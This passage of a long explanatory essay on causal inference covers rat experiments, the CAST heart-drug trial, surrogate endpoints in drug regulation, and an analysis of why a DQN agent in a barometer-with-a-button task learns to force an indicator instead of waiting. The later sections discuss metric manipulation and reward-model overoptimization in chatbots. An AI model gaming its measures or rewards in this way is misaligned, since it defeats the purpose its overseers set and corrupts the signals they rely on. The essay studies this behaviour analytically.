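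The third experiment used lights instead of bars. One light had previously led to the second sound, and the other had led to nothing. The two lights should be about equally distracting, so competition should not favor either. If rats reason causally, those with common-cause training should search less after the light that had led to the sound, because that light would explain why the sound had occurred. Among the 64 rats, those with common-cause training instead searched more after that light than after the other (p = 0.039), and those with chain training showed no significant difference.

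The third result counts against the claim that any cause a rat has learned about can explain away a signal, although simple competition doesn't predict the result either. It also leaves open whether a rat's own action can explain away a signal. The second experiment is more relevant to that question, but it is hard to interpret because the group never reproduced the original pattern. Some difference in procedure may have prevented the rats from learning the common-cause structure, or the pattern may not be reliable.

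There is some evidence against competition as the only explanation. *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference* compared rats trained on two events in succession with rats trained on them simultaneously. The groups searched different amounts after pressing a bar to produce the second event. In a control experiment where 16 rats only observed that event, the groups made almost the same number of nose pokes, averaging 2.7 and 2.4. If competition were the only cause, earlier training shouldn't matter among rats that all press the bar, unless the training also changed how long they stayed there.

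### Watching the rats more closely

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), who belonged to neither group, repeated the common-cause experiment in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* with 20 rats of a different strain and sex. As in the earlier studies, the rats searched less after switching on the tone themselves. Those studies had counted responses over 10-second periods, but Bowers and Timberlake tracked each rat continuously and analysed its behaviour in 2-second steps. They also measured contact with the bar and movement around the chamber.

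The two explanations predict different patterns of searching during the tone. If the rat expects less food, it should search less throughout the tone, with the peak at the usual time. If it is busy at the bar, the drop should come mostly at the start, or the whole burst of searching should come later. Bowers and Timberlake also point out that the bar is close enough to the trough for a rat to work the bar while keeping one paw on the feeder. They conclude that the detailed behaviour contradicts both explanations.

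Their own explanation is that pressing the bar is already part of feeding. Hungry rats grab and bite small protruding objects much as they would catch a cricket, so a rat that has just pressed the bar is at a peak in its motivation to feed and responds to the tone differently from a rat that hears it at another time. On this account, the rat need not have worked out that its press caused the tone.

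Bowers and Timberlake add that the causal graph still predicts correctly that the rats search less after making the tone. The graph describes what a rational animal should expect, and a rat's feeding habits could produce the same behaviour without any reasoning about causes. But all of their rats had common-cause training, so the experiment can't show whether the drop in searching depends on what a rat has learned about the tone.

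### A test that would separate the explanations

The evidence supports the claim that rats often look for food less after a signal they have produced themselves. It doesn't establish that they do so because they understand that their press, rather than the usual cause, produced the signal. That explanation requires the drop to depend on the causal structure the rats learned, and the findings on this point conflict.

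A better test would combine the second and third experiments by Burgess and colleagues. Each rat would first learn that one bar produces the tone and another produces an unrelated click. In the test, pressing either bar would retract that bar and sound the tone. The rat's movement, location and motivation to feed would be the same in both cases. The only difference would be whether it already knew that the bar it pressed causes the tone.

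If rats reason about their interventions, then after common-cause training they should search less after pressing the tone bar than after pressing the click bar. They should not show this difference when the tone itself leads to food. Response competition and the feeding account both predict equal searching after the two bars. Only the first few presses would be informative, because the rats would soon learn that the click bar now produces the tone as well. The researchers would also need to record activity at both the bar and the trough every second or two, and to show that the rats search more when the tone comes on its own than when there is no tone.

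## Drugs that corrected a heart-rhythm reading: the CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, hoping to prevent the deaths that these beats predicted. A randomised trial later found that the drugs were killing patients. Many people have these premature beats after a heart attack. They start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, earlier studies had linked more frequent extra beats to a fourfold higher death rate.

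Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. Regulators had approved them for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to patients with milder ones because they believed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. No trial had shown this. Manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs (cited in Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

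The doctors had a better reason to suppress extra heartbeats than someone has to push a barometer needle, because an extra beat could plausibly set off the chaotic rhythm that causes sudden death. But the extra beats might have been only a sign of a damaged heart, which would be equally dangerous without them. The correlation between extra beats and sudden death fitted both explanations, as the same table of 1,000 days fits both the barometer and the thermostat.

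### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. Enrolment began in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The trial tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

The main trial included only people in whom a drug had already corrected the reading. Each patient first went through a run-in period, in which doctors tried the drugs in random order until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Patients whose rhythm got worse, or who couldn't tolerate the drugs, didn't enter the main trial. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 of them (75%) had gone on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them either the drug that had suppressed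 their extra beats or a matching placebo.

The planners were confident enough to design a statistical test for benefit only. The independent board monitoring the results added a boundary for harm before it saw any data, though it didn't expect to need one.

In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The groups were labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y", and the board chose not to find out which was which, because these deaths were only about 5% of the total it expected by the end of the trial. There was some reason to be cautious about early results. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes a trial of the heart drug atenolol in which early results pointed to harm but the final results showed 15% lower mortality. Late reports from the CAST clinics changed the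 September counts to 10 and 22, a difference that would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

By April 1989 the results had crossed the boundary, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. A final report in 1991 added the outstanding data.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
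| **1989 report: number of patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **1991 report: number of patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths and arrests | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |

In the 1989 figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients. Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

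The second stage, CAST-II, continued with moricizine alone. Everyone in the first stage's run-in had taken a drug, so nobody could tell whether the run-in was dangerous. CAST-II therefore randomised patients during its two-week run-in as well, and the final count for those two weeks was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board ended the trial in July 1991. These early deaths suggest that the 1989 figures may understate the harm, since anyone a drug killed during the first stage's run-in was left out of the comparison with placebo.

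### What random assignment did

In ordinary practice, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a rhythm drug based on the patient's extra beats, age and general condition, which also predict death. In a causal graph, each of these factors has an arrow into the choice of treatment. The truncated product deletes those arrows from the calculation. Random assignment stops the factors themselves from affecting which treatment a patient gets, so P(death | drug) in the trial equals P(death | do(drug)), apart from chance differences between the groups. EDT and CDT then both advise against prescribing the drug.

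Without a randomised comparison, the danger was hard to see. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, an early review of the results, notes that the drug companies' records covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of it. CAST's planners had expected 11% of patients to die suddenly within three years, or about 3% in ten months. The 4.5% rate on the drugs was not far above that, and without the 1.2% rate on placebo for comparison, a doctor could easily have blamed the deaths on heart disease.

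In the two CAST trials, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Successful suppression was thus a sign of lower risk. Someone who compared the patients in whom a drug worked with those in whom it failed might have wrongly concluded that suppressing the beats with drugs saved lives. CAST avoided this mistake by first selecting patients whose beats a drug could suppress and then randomly assigning them to the two groups.

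Random assignment does not control what happens after it. Patients and doctors might have behaved differently if they had known who was on a drug, so the trial used a placebo to conceal this from them. Some patients also stop taking their pills, so assignment is only a partial intervention on what they take.

The results also apply most directly to patients like those in the trial, and the *Preliminary report* left open whether they held for others. US regulators restricted the two drugs to treating life-threatening rhythms, and flecainide now carries a boxed warning. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the finding too far, to heart conditions that CAST did not study.

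### Two errors in one prescription

Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather. The drugs, however, caused harm by a route other than the extra beats. Giving them was therefore not an atomic intervention on the extra beats, which would have affected patients only by changing those beats.

Suppose the barometer's button also turns on a lawn sprinkler, which soaks half of all picnics whether or not the sun is out. A dry picnic then requires both sun and no soaking.

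| Situation | Chance of a dry picnic |
|---|---|
| the reading is high and nobody has pressed the button | 0.82 |
| do(reading = high), with no sprinkler | 0.5 |
| the agent presses the button | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

A person who presses the button and expects 0.82 has made two errors. Mistaking the indicator for a cause accounts for the drop from 0.82 to 0.5, and overlooking the sprinkler accounts for the drop from 0.5 to 0.25. Either error can occur alone. For example, if the thermostat's dial also let gas into the room, turning it up would still warm the room but would be a bad idea because of the gas.

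CAST measured only the combined effect of suppressing the beats and everything else the drugs did. The drugs raised the death rate by 4.6 percentage points. Suppression may have done nothing, leaving the drugs' other effects to account for the whole increase, or it may have prevented some deaths while the other effects caused even more. The trial could not separate these possibilities because it randomised the drug rather than the beats. DeMets and Friedman therefore conclude that suppression may be important but is clearly not sufficient.

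*The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* compares the drugs' effects after two types of heart attack, which leave different traces on an electrocardiogram. After a "non-Q-wave" attack, the risk of death on the drugs was 8.7 times that on placebo, compared with 1.7 times after a "Q-wave" attack. According to the paper, this suggests that the drugs are dangerous when part of the heart is short of blood, rather than when it is scarred. New heart attacks and angina were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups of CAST, so the drugs may have made such episodes deadlier without making them more frequent.

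Comparing treatments with different side effects helps to show whether the extra beats contribute to deaths. Pavia and Wilkoff describe two trials of another rhythm drug, amiodarone, in *Preventing sudden death in coronary cardiomyopathy*. In a European trial, it reduced arrhythmic deaths by 35% but left total mortality unchanged. In a Canadian trial of patients with frequent extra beats, it reduced arrhythmic deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests by 49%. Total mortality was 21% lower, but that difference could have been due to chance. A rhythm drug can therefore prevent some arrhythmic deaths, although these trials don't show that amiodarone did so by reducing extra beats.

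Other treatments save lives without relying on suppressing the extra beats. Maloney notes that beta blockers improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to those beats. An implanted defibrillator lets the extra beats continue and stops a lethal rhythm once it starts. In MADIT, a trial comparing defibrillators with drugs in high-risk patients, defibrillators reduced total mortality by 54%.

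In a trial called MUSTT, the reading was whether doctors could provoke an arrhythmia by stimulating the heart electrically. They then chose drugs that prevented it. Patients on those drugs did no better than untreated patients, while those with defibrillators did much better. Defibrillators were not assigned at random in MUSTT, so MADIT is better evidence for them. These results suggest that the extra beats are mainly a sign of danger rather than a cause of it, but none of the trials changed only the beats.

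Like the drugs tested in CAST, milrinone improved a measurement but increased deaths. It improves heart function and the ability to exercise in people with heart failure, but in a trial described by DeMets and colleagues, 30% of the patients who took it died, compared with 24% on placebo.

### Testing whether an indicator is a lever

In medicine, an indicator that stands in for the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, the year CAST stopped two of its drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for one. As *Informed decision-making* explains, Prentice wanted a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome as well. The surrogate must predict the outcome and must also capture all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment. Leaving out the timing of events, the second condition is

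P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, the surrogate must screen off the treatment from the outcome. The thermostat meets this condition if turning the dial is the treatment and the heating is the surrogate. The barometer does not, because a high reading no longer predicts sun once somebody has pressed the button.

The extra heartbeats also don't screen off the drugs from death. Patients with fewer extra beats died less often, and the drugs reduced the extra beats. If the beats did screen off the drugs from death, patients on the drugs should have died less often than patients on placebo, but they died more often.

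The criterion is hard to apply, however. It requires a surrogate to account for the whole difference between treatment groups, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to establish this.

A more basic problem is that conditioning on a surrogate is not the same as setting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of patients are fit and half are unfit. Without a certain drug, the fit patients have low blood pressure and the unfit have high blood pressure. On the drug, everyone's is low. Strokes affect 2% of fit patients, 6% of unfit patients with low blood pressure, and 10% of unfit patients with high blood pressure. The drug therefore cuts the overall stroke rate from 6% to 4%. But among people with low blood pressure, the stroke rate is 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo,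 because only fit patients have low blood pressure without the drug. Prentice's criterion therefore rejects blood pressure as a surrogate, even though lowering it prevents strokes and is the only way the drug works.

A hidden common cause can also mislead in the other direction. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites an example in which the data satisfy the criterion but do not support a causal claim. The guidelines in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* call Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

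A more practical method is to pool many randomised trials and check whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the outcome more. Random assignment keeps differences in patients' fitness from distorting the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome. The evidence is stronger if the treatments work in different ways, because they are then less likely to share a side effect that produces the same benefit.

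Blood pressure does well by this standard. Some drugs lower it by removing salt and water from the body and others by relaxing the arteries, and randomised trials have found that both kinds prevent strokes. This is strong evidence that lowering blood pressure itself prevents strokes, though a new drug could still lower it and do harm in some other way.

### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows companies to use surrogates to support drug approval. Under the legal definitions in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. Under the rule in force in February 2026, FDA's *Approval based on a surrogate endpoint*, a company that gets accelerated approval must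 study the drug further to verify its benefit. If those trials fail to show the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

In the table, blood pressure supports traditional approval for hypertension drugs, whatever their mechanism. A reduction in amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, supports only accelerated approval, and only for monoclonal antibodies. The agency decides each case separately and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be accepted in another.

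Its treatment of bone density shows how this can guard against both of the errors in CAST. A company can use bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after showing that the drug prevents spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The company then already has direct evidence that the drug prevents fractures, and uses the surrogate only to extend that result to men.

Critics think the system is still too lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* objects that the table gives no evidence that the listed surrogates are valid, although drug developers use it as a guide when designing trials. Researchers are also concerned about how often cancer drugs are approved outside the accelerated route, without its requirement for further study. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional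 society for regulatory specialists, reports a *JAMA* study of approvals for adult cancer drugs over the past two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

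## Two learning algorithms and a barometer with a button

The CAST researchers could compare the drugs with placebo because they had a record of who took which. A computer program that learns by trial and error also runs experiments, trying actions and receiving the results. But if its input leaves out its last action, it can't distinguish the readings it forced from those it only observed. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) put two standard algorithms in this position by giving them a barometer with a button, and one of them learned to press the button.

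Both algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase them. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes for each possible observation. Ashton kept the problem simple enough to solve by hand, so we can compare what the algorithms learned with what they should have learned.

### The dog's options

The agent is a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. It can see the barometer and the current weather, but not the air pressure, and it cares about the weather in the next period, when it will be outside. In each period it can wait, press the button, leave with its coat on, or leave without it. Pressing makes the next reading "high" whatever the pressure. Waiting and pressing each cost 1. Leaving ends the episode and brings one of these rewards:

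| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without coat | −8 | 8 |

As in the earlier sections, the barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time and the weather follows the pressure 90% of the time. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low, regardless of the pressure in earlier periods.

After a high reading that nobody forced, the chance of sun is 0.82. Leaving without the coat is then worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After a low reading, the chance of rain is 0.82, and leaving with the coat is worth 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84. After a press, the chance of sun is 0.5, so leaving without the coat is worth 0.

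At a true high reading the dog should clearly leave without its coat. At a low reading it has to choose between the coat, the button and waiting. Waiting costs 1 and gives an even chance of a high reading next time. If the dog keeps waiting until the reading is high, the value V of doing so satisfies

V = −1 + 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × V

which gives V = 3.12. Pressing and then leaving without the coat is worth −1 + 0 = −1. Half of all episodes begin with a high reading, so the average reward per episode is halfway between 5.12 and the value of whatever the dog does at a low reading.

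| What the dog does at a low reading | Value at a low reading | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| waits for a high reading | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| leaves with the coat | 1.84 | 3.48 |
| presses, then leaves without the coat | −1 | 2.06 |

The dog should therefore wait, and pressing is the worst of the three.

### The two algorithms

DQN, short for deep Q-network, became known for learning to play Atari games. For each observation and action it estimates a Q-value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, and it then picks the action with the highest Q-value. A neural network supplies the estimates. After each step, DQN moves its estimate for the action it took towards a target:

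target = reward just received + γ × highest Q-value at the next observation

The discount factor γ, 0.95 in Ashton's description of the task, makes later rewards count for less. The second term is itself an estimate, so the algorithm uses one estimate to correct another. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

DQN also stores its experiences in memory and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Many of these experiences come from earlier policies or random exploration. DQN is therefore off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the best policy from records of the agent following other policies.

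A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the reward to expect from each observation. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the actor makes that action more likely. A2C is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from records of what its current policy has just done, then discards them.

### Ten runs out of ten

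Ashton trained DQN for 100,000 episodes and A2C for 20,000, using the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library. Each algorithm had ten training runs with the pressure as an input and ten without it. Ashton then measured the learned policies over 10,000 episodes.

| Algorithm | Pressure | Mean reward | What the ten runs learned to do when the pressure or reading was low |
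|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | visible | 5.39 | all wait |
| A2C | visible | 4.80 | seven wait, three take the coat |
| DQN | hidden | 2.05 | all press |
| A2C | hidden | 4.15 | all wait |

The two results for hidden pressure are almost exactly the 2.06 and 4.12 calculated above.

The caption for these results in Ashton's paper wrongly names taking the coat as the best strategy, although the text and the rewards both show that it is waiting. Ashton's 2021 conference version has the same error. The row for A2C with visible pressure may also be wrong. It lists seven runs that wait and three that take the coat, which should average about 5.2, but the reported average is about 4.8, which matches three that wait and seven that take the coat. Neither problem affects the runs with hidden pressure.

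In the second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75% of the time. A low reading therefore suggested that the pressure would stay low for a while, which made waiting less attractive. The weather outside the window also became useful, because it depended on the previous period's pressure. All ten A2C runs with hidden pressure learned to follow the barometer except when the reading was low and the sun was out, when the dog waited. Their mean reward was 3.58. Eight of the DQN runs again pressed at every low reading, and the other two pressed unless the reading was high and the sun was out. The mean reward for DQN was 0.87.

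Pressing does more harm here because the low reading that prompted it is still evidence of low pressure. After a true low reading, the chance that the pressure is high is 0.1 now and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3 in the next period. If the dog presses and then leaves, the chance of sun is 0.34, and going without a coat is worth −2.56. Pressing at every low reading earns an average of 0.78 per episode, including the penalty for pressing. A dog that followed the barometer and never pressed would earn 3.48.

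### Goodhart's law, with and without an intervention

Ashton presents the result as a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But a measure can fail for different reasons, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

In the "regressional" form, selecting cases with a high measurement also selects cases with a high error. The dog that waits has this problem because one in ten of its true high readings comes on a low-pressure day. In the "extremal" form, the measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the "adversarial" form, someone with other aims interferes, as the hotel owner did when he pressed the button to keep his guests.

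In the "causal" form, the person who relies on the measure intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this form by whether that person sets a common cause of the measure and the goal, a variable on the path between them, or the measure itself. They call the last "metric manipulation". Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve learning and makes the grades useless for judging it. Ashton assigns the dog's button to this form.

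A waiting dog and a pressing dog both aim for a high reading. The waiting dog selects from readings that occur naturally, so the link between reading and pressure stays in place. The pressing dog breaks that link by changing the reading itself. Aiming at an indicator that has no effect on the outcome therefore isn't always a mistake, since a dog gains by waiting for a high reading.

A common cause can also make selection useless. Developers can train a chatbot using scores from a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will rate highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model might then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for a high score would produce longer answers that were no better.

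### One estimate for two kinds of high reading

DQN's mistake starts with its input, because when the pressure is hidden, it observes "high" whether the reading came from the air pressure or from the button. It therefore has only one estimate of the value of leaving without a coat at a high reading, although the actual value is 5.12 in one case and 0 in the other.

Consider a simpler learner that keeps its estimates in a table and sets each one to the average of its targets. Let f be the fraction of its stored "high, then leave without the coat" records in which the reading was true. The estimated value of a high reading is then 5.12 × f. The one-step target for pressing is

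−1 + 0.95 × 5.12 × f

because a press costs 1 and always leads to "high". Waiting also costs 1 but leads to "high" only half the time. As long as the learner rates a high reading above a low one, pressing will look better than waiting.

Pressing also has to be worth more than the coat, which is worth 1.84. This requires 0.95 × 5.12 × f to be more than 2.84, so f must be above about 58%. This threshold isn't in Ashton's paper, but it follows from the paper's rewards and discount factor. With the library's default γ of 0.99, the threshold would be 56%.

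A learner that begins by acting at random starts just above the threshold. If it chooses among the four actions with equal probability, it makes an average of two decisions per episode, one at the start and one after a wait or a press. The first reading and any reading after a wait are true, so an episode has an average of 0.75 true high readings and 0.5 forced ones, which makes f 0.75 / 1.25 = 60%. Pressing then appears to be worth 1.92, slightly more than the coat. The learner concludes that it should press, even though its records include many walks in the rain after a press.

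This is the naive indicator rule. It arises because the table doesn't record whether the dog pressed the button, so forced readings get some of the credit that belongs to true ones.

### Old records or bootstrapping?

Ashton suggested that DQN fails because of experience replay and off-policy learning. The replay memory does not include the previous action, so it mixes rewards that followed true readings with rewards that followed forced ones. Off-policy updates then credit policies that press the button with rewards earned by policies that don't. A2C may do better because it learns only from its current policy. Ashton found A2C's success surprising because its input is just as incomplete, and wondered whether the result was an artefact of this environment.

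Another explanation is that DQN bootstraps after a single step. When the dog presses, DQN adds the penalty for the press to its estimate for "high", which includes all the true readings, instead of using the outcome of the walk. An algorithm that used the outcome would learn that pressing and then leaving earned −1 on average.

The library's defaults support this explanation. The early DQN code in Stable-Baselines3 uses a one-step target, and the documentation for a later release, version 2.2.1, lists the same main settings, so the exact version Ashton used probably matters little. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.a2c.a2c*, A2C instead collects five steps at a time and adds up the rewards that followed each action. It uses the critic's estimate only if the episode is still going when the five steps end. If the dog presses and leaves straight afterwards, both steps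 will usually be in the same batch, so A2C counts the wet walk against the press. Only a press on the fifth step depends on the critic's estimate for "high".

We can separate the two explanations by imagining a learner that is on-policy but bootstraps after one step. Suppose it has already learned to wait. Nearly all its recent high readings are true, so it values "high" at 5.12. With discounting, the value of waiting satisfies V = −1 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × V), so V = 2.73. If the learner then tries the button once, the one-step target is −1 + 0.95 × 5.12 = 3.86, so pressing looks better than waiting and it starts to press. Throwing away old records therefore wouldn't have been enough to keep A2C waiting; it also needed the rewards that actually followed a press.

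Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use the same difference to test for missing information. One-step learning assumes that each observation contains everything relevant about the past, a condition called the Markov property, while averaging the full rewards does not. The two methods agree when the property holds, and Allen and colleagues prove that the methods almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where it doesn't.

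One example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the first square shows whether the prize is up or down at the far end. The junction looks the same either way, so a model built only from what the agent currently sees predicts that going up will succeed half the time, though an agent that remembers the colour can succeed every time. For the dog that has acted at random, the one-step value of pressing at a low reading is 1.92, while the rewards from pressing and then leaving without a coat average −1. A gap that large suggests that a high reading doesn't always mean the same thing.

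### Policies that a learner can settle on

The table learner has a further problem, because the value of f depends on its own policy. The more often the dog presses, the less a high reading is worth. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in problems of this general kind, where the results depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In one of the paper's examples, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it always gives way.

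Their main theorem is that a learner that acts on Q-values can only settle on a ratifiable policy, given two assumptions. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues assume that in the long run the learner almost always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and that if its policy settles down, its Q-values become accurate for that policy. If some other action were better under the policy the learner had reached, that action would therefore have a higher Q-value, and the learner would switch to it.

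A ratifiable policy is not always a good one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5. But whatever the agent's policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy and the only one the learner can settle on, even though it earns less.

In some problems the learner can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts the choice from the traveller's policy and goes to that city. If the traveller always chooses one city, the other is better. Only an even mixture is ratifiable, and a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't settle on a mixture.

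The dog's problem doesn't strictly fit the theorem. The weather and the button work the same way under any policy, and only what a high reading means changes with the policy. Bell and colleagues left hidden information for later work, along with methods like A2C that adjust a policy directly. But the reasoning still applies to the table learner, whose estimates for a low reading would be as follows.

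| Current policy at a low reading | True share of high readings (f) | Estimated value of pressing | What looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 100% | 3.86 | pressing |
| leave with the coat | 100% | 3.86 | pressing |
| press | 50% | 1.43 | the coat, at 1.84 |

None of these policies is ratifiable by the learner's own estimates. The only ratifiable policy would be to press at about 71% of low readings and take the coat at the rest, which brings f down to 58%. A learner that always takes its top-rated action should therefore alternate between pressing and taking the coat, like the traveller who can't settle on a city. If it used the rewards that actually followed each action, waiting would be ratifiable, because it would be worth 2.73, compared with 1.84 for the coat and −1 for pressing.

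### Why DQN kept pressing

Yet all ten of Ashton's DQN runs settled on pressing, and old records can't explain why. The early code gathers 50,000 steps before it starts to learn, and its memory holds a million, so it would probably have kept its random early records throughout training. But f was only 60% in those records, and every episode of the pressing policy adds records with an average f of 50%, so the overall f should soon have fallen below the threshold.

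Another default setting, the loss function, may be responsible. The table learner's estimate is the average of its targets, which minimizes the squared error. The DQN code instead minimizes the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. An error smaller than 1 pulls on the estimate in proportion to its size, while any larger error pulls only as hard as an error of 1. This makes training steadier, but when rewards are as far apart as 8 and −8, the estimate moves close to whichever is more common.

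Suppose half the high readings are true and half are forced. Leaving without a coat then meets sun 66% of the time, and the estimate q settles where the two pulls balance:

0.66 × (8 − q) = 0.34

This gives q = 7.5, far above the true average of 2.56. The same calculation gives the coat at a low reading a value of 3.8 instead of 1.84. Pressing appears to be worth 0.95 × 7.5 − 1 = 6.1, so it still looks much better than the coat even when half the high readings are forced. In terms of Bell and colleagues' theorem, the Q-values never become accurate, so the learner can settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable.

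This calculation treats DQN's network as a table, and apparently no published experiment tests it. It fits the runs with visible pressure, where the Huber loss overstates the values but still ranks waiting above the coat. If it is right, Ashton's result has two causes. Bootstrapping from a merged observation initially makes pressing the button attractive, and the loss function keeps it attractive after the dog has been rained on many times.

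### Experiments that would decide

The simplest test of Ashton's explanation is to rerun A2C with batches of one step instead of five. It would still be on-policy and have no memory of old records, so on Ashton's account it should still learn to wait. If bootstrapping is the important difference, it should start pressing, at least some of the time. A2C's critic minimizes squared error, so the Huber loss wouldn't complicate the result.

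The reverse test would let DQN use several steps of real rewards while keeping its replay memory. Stable-Baselines3 added this option in release 2.7.0 (July 2025), so a researcher can turn it on by changing one setting. They should also divide all the rewards by 20, so that nearly every error is below 1 and the Huber loss behaves like squared error. Without this scaling, the result could be hard to interpret, because leaving without a coat after a press brings rewards of 8 and −8 equally often, and the Huber loss then has no single best estimate.

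DQN should keep pressing the button after both changes if replay and off-policy learning cause the pressing, and should stop if bootstrapping causes it. Dividing the rewards without changing the number of steps would test the role of the Huber loss. DQN should then waver between the button and the coat instead of settling on the button.

More recent work has tested other agents on problems where the outcome depends on the agent's policy, but has not tested them on the barometer problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst plausible results. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the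 best policy. It also did as well as possible in Death in Damascus.

Comparing policies avoids the trap that Bell and colleagues describe, because the agent never compares actions while holding its policy fixed. But the agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, because the researchers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, whereas Ashton's dog had to learn from experience what its button did. The new agent also handles only single decisions so far, while the dog's mistake involves two steps, pressing the button and then walking.

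### What the dog needs to remember

Ashton noted that adding earlier observations and actions to the input might solve the problem. In the first experiment, adding the last action is enough. "High after a press" and "high without a press" then have separate estimates, and a learner that averages its targets will value leaving without a coat at 0 in the first case and 5.12 in the second. After a press, the dog's best option is to wait for a true reading, which is worth 2.73. Pressing at a low reading is therefore worth 0.95 × 2.73 − 1 = 1.59, less than the coat and much less than waiting. Even one-step learning puts the three options in the right order, because the reading and the last action together contain everything the dog could know about the weather on its walk.

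When the pressure persists, the dog has to remember both its last action and what the barometer showed before a press. If it presses and then leaves, the chance of sun is 0.34 when the earlier reading was low and 0.66 when it was high. Readings from before that help a little too, but their influence halves with each period. After a true low reading, the chance of high pressure is 0.1, and if the dog then keeps pressing, that chance rises to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 over the next three periods. Instead of storing a long history, the dog could keep a running probability that the pressure is high and update it each period, ignoring any reading it forced.

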